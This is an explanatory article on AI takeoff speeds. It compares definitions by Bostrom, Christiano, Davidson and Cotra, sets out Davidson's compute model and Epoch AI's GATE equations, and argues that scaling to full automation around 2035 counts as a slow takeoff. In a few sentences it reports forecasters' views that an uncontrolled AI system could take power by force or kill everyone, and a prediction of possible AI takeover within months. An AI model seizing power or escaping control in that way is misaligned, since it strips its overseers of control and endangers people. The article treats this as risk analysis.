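# Slow and fast AI takeoff: steady scaling to full automation around 2035 compared with a sudden paradigm shift

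## What do "slow" and "fast" AI takeoff mean?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that does a modest share of human work to AI that does all of it or far exceeds human abilities. AI Impacts, a research group, describes it as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Forecasters disagree about whether this will take days, years or decades. This matters for policy because a long transition gives engineers and governments time to find faults in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive.

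A slow takeoff usually means one that lasts years or more, with weaker AI visibly changing the world before the strongest AI exists. A fast takeoff lasts from days to a year or two, with little visible change beforehand. These definitions are rough. The writers who popularized the terms were measuring different things, so a five-year takeoff can be slow on one scale and moderate on another.

### Compute, algorithms and paradigms

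The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the current paradigm, a company first trains the network to predict text, then trains it further by reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

"Compute" refers to the chips used to train or run an AI system and the number of arithmetic operations they carry out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the American policy institute RAND, reports that the compute used to train the leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Performance has improved fairly regularly as compute has grown, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Each doubling of an input such as compute or data improves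 performance by about the same fraction.

Algorithmic progress also helps, by getting the same ability out of fewer operations. Effective compute combines the two gains by multiplying the compute used in training by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company trains its next model with ten times the operations and algorithms that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold, or about one and a half orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Adding chips requires factories and power stations, while improving algorithms requires ideas and some computers to test them on, so algorithms can in principle improve much faster if something speeds up the supply of ideas.

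A new paradigm would be a different basic method of building AI. Sarma and colleagues give the example of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that text-predicting models cannot reach human-level intelligence. He has proposed systems that learn abstract representations of the world by observing it.

### Timeline, duration and continuity

People who argue about takeoff are often answering different questions, one of which is when advanced AI will arrive. A forecaster's timeline is the date by which they expect some milestone, and it depends heavily on the milestone. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that some leaders of the top AI companies expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do) within one to four years. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every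 task. The same researchers gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Duration is how long the transition takes once it has begun. Continuity is whether progress follows its earlier trend or contains a jump, a gain much larger than the trend predicted. The textbook chapter *Takeoff*, from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, distinguishes continuity from speed by calling it a measure of surprise. If AI capability doubled in a year, then in six months, then in three, progress would be accelerating rapidly, but anyone who had plotted the earlier doublings could have predicted the next one. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also separates the two, and adds that a takeoff can be fast without departing from previous trends, without any company or country pulling far ahead of the others, and without a loop in which AI improves AI.

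Any answer to one question can be combined with any answer to the others. In the invented examples below, "early" means the takeoff begins before 2030, and "late" means it begins in the 2040s.

| Timeline | Duration | Continuity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Short | Smooth | AI research speeds up month by month from 2027, and AI goes from a fifth of cognitive work to all of it by the end of 2028 |
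| Early | Short | Jump | In 2028 one company finds a far better training method and within weeks has AI that can do every job |
| Early | Long | Smooth | AI can do a fifth of cognitive work in 2028 and adds a few points a year until 2050 |
| Early | Long | Jump | AI masters office work abruptly in 2028, and robots master manual work just as abruptly in 2045 |
| Late | Short | Smooth | Useful AI needs so much compute that it waits until 2045, but full automation needs only a little more and follows in 2046 |
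| Late | Short | Jump | Progress stalls until 2045, when a new method puts existing chips to far better use |
| Late | Long | Smooth | Chips and algorithms improve sluggishly, and AI goes from a fifth of cognitive work in 2045 to all of it in 2075 |
| Late | Long | Jump | Two breakthroughs, in 2045 and 2065, each open a large block of jobs to AI at once |

The late, short and smooth case sounds the oddest, but a commenter on the forum LessWrong gives a numerical example in the discussion under *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Suppose that the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ operations to train and that superintelligence, AI far better than people at virtually everything, takes 10³⁴. Both figures are enormous, so reaching either would take a long time. But the second is only about 3.3 times the first, so the leading companies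 would cover the gap in eight to ten months if training compute kept growing fourfold to sixfold a year, as it has recently. The takeoff would then be short without any break in the trend.

The best-known scenario in which takeoff is early and short is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They calculated that at 65%, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. So a slower pace makes takeoff start later and last longer. When takeoff starts and how long it lasts are separate questions, but the answers tend to be correlated, which is probably one reason people confuse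 them.

### Four ways to measure a takeoff

The classic definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measures the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. As AI Impacts describes Bostrom's scale, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The scale is easy to grasp, but its endpoints are vague. AI already beats people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do, so there may be no particular month when it reaches "human level".

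*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with an acceleration spread across the whole economy. He calls a takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history, and because it might last only several years, it would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

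A major advantage of Christiano's test is that statisticians could apply it. It also depends on how quickly businesses and governments adopt AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that it can give a different result from Bostrom's measure if rapid gains happen inside laboratories before anyone deploys the resulting systems.

Tom Davidson's answer to this was to measure what AI could do, whether or not anyone has it do so. Davidson (2023), in *Takeoff speeds report*, mainly counts the years between two points: when AI could first readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and when it could do the same for all of them. The terms need some unpacking:

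- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts. Turning the wrench does not.
- Each task has a weight equal to its share of what people earned in 2020. Twenty per cent therefore means the tasks that brought in a fifth of the money, however many tasks that is.
- "Readily" means that adapting the AI and the workflow would be profitable, and that an organisation which made it a priority could finish within a year.
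- "Automate" requires enough chips to run AI in place of all the workers who do those tasks. One brilliant system that can only run in a single copy automates very little.

Davidson concedes that nobody can yet measure most of these quantities straightforwardly. This is a serious drawback, because two careful people could look at the AI of December 2026 and disagree about whether it has passed 20%. But the definition does provide a start and an end that a model can calculate, and it separates a takeoff of capabilities from a takeoff of impact. In Davidson's account, either one can be faster than the other. Regulation and caution might hold back very capable AI for decades, so that capabilities take off fast but impact takes off slowly. Or regulation might keep AI almost entirely out of the economy until a system that its makers have failed to control takes power by force, in which case the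 impact would come far more suddenly than the capabilities did.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes the newest of the four definitions in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). She calls the terms in the classic definition "very slippery" and instead measures takeoff by progress in physical technologies. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, those fields would make in each calendar year.

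Cotra describes three views of AI takeoff. On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Centuries' worth of inventions then arrive in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, this feedback loop needs factories, robots and chip plants as well as software, so it builds more gradually, and people can see its physical effects before AI has fully automated science. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. On the third view, there is no takeoff, and AI either speeds research up somewhat or merely keeps it from slowing down. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe hold this third view, often along with very short timelines to something they call AGI.

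Cotra thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a rather mild version of it in mind. Measuring from a milder milestone makes the takeoff look longer, even when the forecast is the same. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this problem by defining its milestones precisely. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures takeoff from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

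The four definitions can classify the same takeoff differently. Suppose a company goes from automated coding to superintelligence within a year while shops and factories carry on as before, and the superintelligence then rebuilds the economy in a few months. This takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition, if automated coding counts as roughly human level. It is fast by Christiano's, because output never had time to double over four years. It is also fast by Cotra's, because a flat line is followed by a near-vertical one. It could be slow or fast by Davidson's, since AI might have passed the 20% mark several years before that one-year jump began.

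### Why "slow" can mean more, sooner

Suppose two forecasters agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2035. One expects a slow takeoff, with AI doing a fifth of cognitive work by 2030 and most of it by 2033. The other expects a fast takeoff, with AI still doing a few per cent of it in 2034. The forecaster who expects a slow takeoff expects more change from AI at every date before 2035. Christiano wrote in his 2018 essay that slow takeoff means "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner".

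Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing defender of fast takeoff, called this framing disingenuous in the chat log that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published. He objected that slow-takeoff views usually imply that AI has its large impact later, counting from today. The impact comes "sooner" only relative to the date of superintelligence, on which the two sides disagree. On the graph he considers correct, the slow line starts to rise a little before the fast line peaks, and it peaks later.

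Both comparisons are valid, but they hold different things fixed. Christiano's fixes the date of superintelligence. Davidson offers a third, which fixes the amount of effective compute that AGI requires. In that case AGI arrives earlier in a slow takeoff, because useful early systems help to build the later ones, whereas in a fast takeoff the early systems contribute little and people have to do nearly all the work. This is a good reason not to read "slow" as "late", but it does not fully answer Yudkowsky's objection. Someone who expects a single insight to make general intelligence possible may also think that AGI needs much less compute than Christiano thinks it does, in which case the fast takeoff can come first.

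Yudkowsky also rejected Christiano's description of the fast-takeoff view, in which economic growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5% until AI abruptly killed everyone, in which case the economic statistics would never show a takeoff.

Some writers want to drop the words "slow" and "fast" because they are so easily misunderstood. One, who called "slow takeoff" a "terrible term" in a LessWrong post, had long thought it meant a takeoff that takes more calendar time, and feared that policymakers would make the same mistake and relax. The post proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. One commenter objected that "soft" and "smooth" still suggest a pace at which ordinary people could keep track and stay in control, when the events might look very abrupt to them. Another preferred to ask whether one project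 would pull ahead or many would advance together, which they thought was what most people really cared about.

The most practical suggestion in that discussion was to stop choosing between two words such as "slow" and "fast", because one person may define a slow takeoff as lasting more than ten years and another as lasting more than six months. The commenter advised stating a beginning, an end and a length of time instead, and others suggested saying "a months-long takeoff" or "a years-long takeoff". Dropping the two-word choice seems right, because new adjectives would fix the confusion between speed and smoothness but leave the endpoints as unclear as before.

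In 2018 Christiano argued that slow takeoff was likelier, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that he still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three. By November 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months. This forecast could still fit a slow takeoff in some senses, because progress can be smooth on a short timeline and AI has already had considerable visible influence on the world. But if AI transformed the economy by 2028, world output would not have had time to double over four years first, so the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's own definition, even if progress had been smooth throughout.

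### Three paths to full automation

Full automation means that AI and robots can do every economically useful task at least as well and as cheaply as people. Full cognitive automation means the same thing but excludes physical work. Of the many imaginable routes to full automation, three cover most of the disagreement in late 2026.

In the steady scaling scenario, companies keep adding compute and improving algorithms within the current paradigm at roughly the recent pace, and full automation arrives around 2035. The takeoff lasts years and doesn't greatly surprise people who follow the trends. In *AI in 2040*, a recorded discussion among staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the speakers consider economic growth of 10% a year by 2035. They joke that economists will call this figure insanely high and AI researchers will call it insanely low. Many forecasters now expect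 the decisive events much earlier than 2035, and others think the current paradigm will never achieve full automation.

Acceleration through automated AI research also starts from the current paradigm, but AI takes over more and more of the work of improving AI, so progress speeds up. If better software can keep accelerating this loop without more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. On this path, takeoff can be short but still fairly smooth, with progress accelerating without a sudden jump.

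The remaining path is a stall followed by a new paradigm. Current methods stop yielding much, perhaps for years, while companies keep building data centres or at least keep the ones they have. When somebody finds a better method, the chips to run it already exist (a "compute overhang"), so AI could make the remaining progress very quickly. *Takeoff* presents such overhangs as an argument for expecting fast or discontinuous takeoffs. On this path, takeoff may start late and be very short, with a sudden jump in progress that a forecast based only on the earlier trend would miss.

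One of these paths can lead to another. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario similar to *AI 2027* but set later, splits into two branches. In the slow branch, AI learns continually but is held back by a shortage of data. In the fast branch, AI systems that have already automated coding need about one more month of improvement to automate all of AI research. They then help invent a new paradigm of brain-like algorithms that learn from far less data. Automated research could therefore produce the breakthrough that people make in the third path.

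## How could scaling alone bring full automation by around 2035?

The steady path depends on a feedback loop. More effective compute lets AI take over more tasks, and customers pay for that work. AI companies spend this revenue, plus whatever investors will provide in expectation of future revenue, on more chips and better algorithms, which increase effective compute again.

Anthropic, a leading AI company, increased its annualised revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A November estimate on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page says that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year.

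Whether and when the loop leads to full automation depends mainly on how much more effective compute is needed and how fast effective compute grows. Two models give numerical estimates of this.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 report, the source of the 20%-to-100% definition of takeoff, also contains a model of the loop. Davidson places every AI system on a single scale, the effective compute used to train it, and assumes that systems higher on the scale can do more.

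The top of the scale is the training requirement, which is the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily do every cognitive task. Davidson's median guess is 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. This is the most subjective number in the model, and his central date for full cognitive automation, about 2043, depends heavily on it.

The model also depends on how much more effective compute is needed for AI that can do all cognitive tasks than for AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude, but the model allows anything from one order of magnitude to nine.

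A comparison with chimpanzees suggests that AI able to do all human work might need only about ten times the compute of AI able to do a fifth of it. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and perhaps no amount of training would get a chimpanzee to do a fifth of human work. Making a neural network three times larger, with training data to match, takes about ten times the compute. Automating only part of a job is also hard, because its tasks are interdependent. AI that can take over a fifth of the work may therefore arrive only shortly before AI that can take over all of it.

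However, machines often automate some tasks with methods that don't work for others. Davidson suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, without coming close to general intelligence. AI is unusually good at work where it has plenty of data or a computer can check the answer, so it might do a fifth of all tasks long before it can do the rest.

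The evidence from late 2026 seems to favour a wide gap. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In the same month, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

Davidson then assumes that AI's success attracts more spending. AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. When Davidson wrote, the world was spending about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research, so spending had a lot of room to grow. Returns diminish because researchers duplicate one another's work and good ideas become harder to find. Even so, Davidson expected effective compute in the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold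 a year, and possibly a hundredfold, as AI went from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%.

Assuming AI reaches 100% automation by 2100, Davidson gave about even odds that going from 20% to 100% would take less than three years, and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten. But these figures include AI's own contribution to AI research, which shortened the transition by a factor of about 2.5 in the simulations. Without that contribution, a three-year transition would take seven or eight years. So if AI reaches 20% in 2027 and further progress comes from scaling alone, Davidson's model implies full automation around 2035.

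### GATE: adding the rest of the economy

Epoch AI's GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) simulates the same loop across the whole economy. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three modules.

The first module converts money into effective compute. Software efficiency, *S*, is the amount of useful work that each operation does, and it improves with yearly research spending, *R*:

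growth rate of *S* = θ × *S*^(−φ) × *R*^λ

θ is the basic productivity of research. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If λ is below 1, doubling the budget produces less than double the progress. Hardware efficiency follows an equation of the same form, with an important difference. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only the chips that companies buy afterwards. The stock of chips also loses about 30% of its capacity a year to wear and obsolescence. Expanding it in a hurry is disproportionately expensive, partly because a chip factory takes around two years to build.

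The second module converts effective compute into automation. Let *E* be the effective compute behind the best AI system, *T* the amount that full automation requires, and Δ the gap in orders of magnitude, an idea GATE takes from Davidson. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at its starting value, *f*₀, until *E* comes within Δ orders of magnitude of *T*. After that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of *E*:

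share of tasks = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (log *E* − log *T* + Δ) / Δ

If the starting share is 20% and the gap is four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points. This assumes a straight line for convenience, and users can substitute another curve.

The third module works out what the economy produces. Output depends on ordinary capital, on fixed resources such as land, and on a combined measure of labour, *L*, to which people and AI both contribute:

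*L* = (∫ *L*ᵢ^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

*L*ᵢ is the labour that goes into task *i*. Because ρ is negative, tasks depend on one another, and a shortage of labour for one task limits *L*. Suppose, as an illustration, that ρ is −1 and AI provides unlimited labour for every task it can do. Automating half of all tasks then only doubles *L* if the displaced workers stay idle, and quadruples it if they all move to the remaining tasks. Automating 90% multiplies *L* by 10 in the first case and by 100 in the second. Automating the last few tasks therefore has a very large effect, and growth in GATE accelerates most when automation is nearly complete.

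An imaginary planner decides how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital. Users can change the training requirement, the gap, the returns to research, the physical limits on hardware and software, and how easily workers move between tasks. They can also make investors uncertain about whether full automation is possible, or make them ignore research benefits that go to other people.

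Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, reports that even on conservative assumptions about research, the world can assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. In the model, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent rate of about 3% a year while automation is under way. Investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025.

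The model's investment results are hard to believe. With default settings, its planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI later reported a simulation in which the best level of investment for 2025 was $25 trillion. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the hosts were startled that the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in the default scenario. The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which full automation would capture, and because in the standard version it knows that full automation will work.

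Real investors don't know this, and Yafah Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data and trends, calls GATE's treatment of investment its biggest flaw. In the discussion *AI in 2040*, recorded in 2025, Edelman suggests a cruder rule, in which investors put in about ten times what AI currently earns. Each further tenfold expansion of infrastructure also takes a year longer than the one before, so three would take one, two and three years, or six in all.

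GATE also assumes that enough compute and innovation will eventually automate any task. It therefore can't be evidence that scaling will succeed, but it is useful for working out what would follow if scaling did. Epoch AI itself recommends treating the results as qualitative.

### A worked example: from 20% to 100%

The dates in these models come from simple arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2027 and that reaching 100% takes four more orders of magnitude of effective compute. The number of years needed is four divided by the base-ten logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI reaches 100% in 4 years. If it grows threefold a year, it gains 0.48 of an order of magnitude annually, and AI reaches 100% after 8.4 years, in 2035.

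This table gives the year in which the crossing ends under other assumptions, always starting in January 2027.

| Gap between 20% and 100% | Twofold growth a year | Threefold | Fivefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 2033 | 2031 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 2040 | 2035 | 2032 | 2031 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 2046 | 2039 | 2035 | 2033 |

Recent growth in effective compute has been close to that in the right-hand column. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. *GATE* cites studies in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, which makes the same compute 1.7 to 2.5 times as effective each year. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly 7- to 13-fold growth in effective compute a year.

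If AI reaches 20% in 2027 and the gap is four orders of magnitude, progress at the recent pace would bring full automation by about 2031. It would arrive in 2035 instead only if AI reached 20% later, the gap were wider or progress slowed.

The calculation can also start from Davidson's training requirement of 10³⁶ operations at 2020 efficiency, which avoids guessing when AI reaches 20%. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast written when Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were new, estimates that the largest training runs of 2024 used perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Four years of algorithmic progress would make each of those operations worth between 8 and 40 at 2020 efficiency, leaving a gap of around eight orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year until 2030 and threefold a year after that, it reaches 10³⁶ in 2034 or 2035.

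This date is earlier than Davidson's 2043 partly because Davidson's central scenario started too low. It assumed that the largest models of 2022 used around 10²⁴ operations, while *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that GPT-4, trained that year, used about 2 × 10²⁵. The agreement with 2035 shouldn't inspire much confidence, because an error of two orders of magnitude in the training requirement, which would be small for a number like this, moves the date by about four years.

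### What could slow the growth of compute around 2030?

Both routes to 2035 in the worked example include slower growth than in recent years. There are good reasons to expect a slowdown, and money is probably the most important.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the biggest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on capital investments in 2026 and still fall short of demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected over $1 trillion for 2027, close to 1% of world output.

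The leading AI companies have been growing faster than the industry as a whole, which can't go on indefinitely. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together held 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If both companies' compute grew fourfold a year while the world's tripled, a combined share of 20% would rise to about 80% within five years. After that, they couldn't expand much faster than the world builds chips.

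Epoch AI estimates that keeping up fourfold growth from then on would require AI investment to more than double every year, even as chips improve. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The global build-out may already be slowing a little. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

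Progress would continue even if growth slowed. With flat spending, companies would still add chips for years, and each dollar buys roughly 30% more computing power every year.

Electricity could also run short. In a study described in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI projected that if the trends up to 2025 continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. All the data centres OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 had a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI judged that companies could probably get the chips and the money but might not find enough power.

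Shortages of high-bandwidth memory, and of the special packaging that joins it to the processor, also limit production of the most advanced chips. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025. Since the AI industry can't take much more from other users, further growth has to come from new factories.

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that by then developers will have used up the natural text available for training. Repeating the progress of the six or so years after ChatGPT appeared would then take another 20 to 25 years. This is the most pessimistic forecast here, and it predates the 2026 surge in AI revenue. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic about this decade, concluding that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep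 growing exponentially until 2030, barring a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation, or a shortage of chips or power.

If training compute grew at a third of its recent pace, measured in orders of magnitude, it would grow 1.7-fold a year instead of fivefold. If algorithms kept improving as before, effective compute would still grow about three- to fourfold a year, and the worked example would end in 2034 or 2035.

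But algorithms may not keep improving as before. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, and Edelman think algorithmic progress comes mostly from running experiments, many of them large, so it slows when compute growth slows. If both slow to a third of their recent pace, tenfold growth becomes roughly twofold, and the 2035 date moves to 2040 or a little earlier. They are quite uncertain about this. If good ideas matter more than big experiments, algorithms would become the main driver of progress as compute growth slowed.

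### Why AI that is expensive to run would spread gradually

Once a company has trained an AI that can do some job, it still needs enough chips to run the AI everywhere that job exists. Running a trained model is called inference. In GATE, the number of "digital workers" available for a task is the compute allocated to that task divided by the compute each worker needs.

Extra inference can substitute for training, up to a point. An AI can work longer on a problem, or try many answers and keep the best. According to *GATE*, one order of magnitude of training compute is worth about one or two orders of magnitude of inference compute. At the less favourable rate, AI can already do a task that would normally require a training run ten times larger than any so far, but at 100 times the usual running cost. If the largest training run then grows threefold a year, the cost falls to about 11 times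 the usual level after one year and is nearly normal after two. In the meantime, people will use the AI only where the work is worth the price, so they may use it for difficult mathematical problems long before they use it for routine paperwork.

Estimates of how much AI the world can run show the same pressure. AI models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla imagine running a large open model on all of Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second with short requests, but only 500 million with requests 16 times longer, like those AI agents make when they work through a large project.

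Emberson and Sevilla estimate that capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, although their measures of demand are rough. The hourly rental price of an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which is consistent with a shortage.

The main counterargument is that training takes far more compute than running a single copy. Davidson gives the example of an AI trained with 10³² operations over four months. If the AI needs 10¹⁶ operations a second to run, a tenth of the computers that trained it could run about 100 million copies. The company that trained it would seem to have all the workers it could want from the first day. But if each copy needs 100 times more compute to do the work well, the same computers could run only a million.

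The memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the best models, or billions using efficient open ones, according to an October 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. The world has billions of workers, so agents using the best models would still be far fewer than human workers.

Costs are also falling fast. In September Epoch AI estimated that the price of any given level of AI performance had dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in less than two years. High running costs would therefore spread the effects of each new ability over a year or two, but could hardly delay them for decades. Work that only the newest and most expensive models can do would face the longest delays.

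### Who expects the 2030s, and when would the robots arrive?

The most detailed recent argument for 2035 comes from a discussion between Sevilla and Edelman. They project that the largest training run of 2030 will use about 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times more than the largest of 2025. The roughly 10,000-fold increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 brought a large advance, and they expect another, with AI able to write essentially all code and solve hard scientific problems. They expect some tasks to remain out of reach, perhaps including fine motor control and tracking a strategic situation over a long period. Another hundredfold increase in compute, at a slower pace, might let AI do these too by 2034.

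One forecaster gives 2034 as the most likely date for full cognitive automation and the other gives 2035, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. One of the two puts the median, the date by which they think the chance is even, perhaps a decade later than the most likely year, because they see more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up.

Both speakers stress that the exercise is crude, and parts of it are already out of date. One said they would "not be that surprised" if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years, and AI solved it in little more than one. The speakers also thought AI companies might double their revenue every year until 2030, but Anthropic more than tripled its revenue in three months. Mathematical progress and revenue growth have both been faster than this path assumed, which makes 2035 look somewhat late for automating the cognitive half of the work.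 Epoch AI's disappointing results with real office tasks are a reason not to make the date too much earlier.

Full automation also requires automating physical work. GATE leaves this out by assuming that AI without a body can replace human labour in every task, which Epoch AI admits is unrealistic. Sevilla and Edelman cite an estimate that Americans spend only about 30% of their working time on tasks they could do entirely remotely. Automating those tasks over a decade might raise economic growth to 10% a year, but one of the speakers doubts that growth could reach 30% without robots.

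Robots are a harder problem for the steady path than software, because a company can copy software in moments but has to manufacture each robot. The speakers put the price of a humanoid robot at $100,000 to $1 million, and it still works less well than a person. At the lower price, $100 billion buys 1 million robots and $10 trillion buys 100 million.

In this scenario, companies start building robots in earnest around 2035, when AI is good enough to control them. The robots then help build more robots. By 2038 there are hundreds of millions or even billions of them, and by about 2040 machines can do nearly all human work.

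The robot build-out is probably the weakest part of the forecast. A billion robots at $100,000 each would cost $100 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year, so either the price would have to fall sharply or building them would take longer than three years. The speakers disagree about how much AI would help. Edelman thinks AI could quickly make robots cheaper by testing a huge number of designs in parallel. Until then, unskilled workers could do skilled manual jobs by following an AI's instructions on their phones. Sevilla expects robot design to improve mainly through building a version, watching people use it and fixing what goes wrong, which takes time however clever the designer is.

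On the steady path, 2035 is a reasonable date for full cognitive automation. Full automation in the strict sense, which includes robots, would come closer to 2040 even if the factories were built on schedule.

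## Why would full automation by 2035 count as slow?

The steady path counts as slow because it reaches full automation gradually, not because it ends in 2035. AI takes about eight years to go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it, and people see large effects well before the end.

Sevilla and Edelman describe a scenario for Epoch AI in which, by 2030, AI can handle call centres, draft contracts and write nearly all code. AI companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and economic growth in rich countries might rise from about 2% a year to 4%. Some firms still pay people to review AI's work, until competitors undercut them by doing without reviewers. Governments would have about five years to react to changes like these before AI could do every cognitive task.

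The four ways of measuring a takeoff still give different verdicts on this path.

| Measure | What happens on the steady path | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: time from human-level AI to superintelligence | AI matches people at every cognitive task around 2035, with no date given for superintelligence | Unsettled; "moderate" if the rest takes months or years |
| Christiano: output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Growth reaches about 10% a year in 2035, then 30% or more once robots are common | Slow, if growth takes at least three years to climb from 10% to 100% |
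| Davidson: time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | About eight years, from 2027 to 2035 | Slow |
| Cotra: pace of progress in physical technology | Robots and factories multiply over several years from the mid-2030s | Slow, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years |

By Bostrom's measure, the steady path may not count as slow, because takeoff may begin only when that path reaches full automation. If "human level" means matching people at everything, the eight years before 2035 don't count as takeoff. By 2035 AI would be far better than people at many tasks, as it already is in parts of mathematics, so superintelligence might follow quickly.

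Eight years is slow on Davidson's measure, even compared with his own forecast, which gave a 50% chance of a crossing in under three years.

### How fast would output have to grow?

Christiano's verdict depends on how long the economy takes to double. At a steady yearly growth rate *g*, doubling takes ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
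| 10% | 7.3 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

The world economy is near the top of this table. The International Monetary Fund forecasts growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

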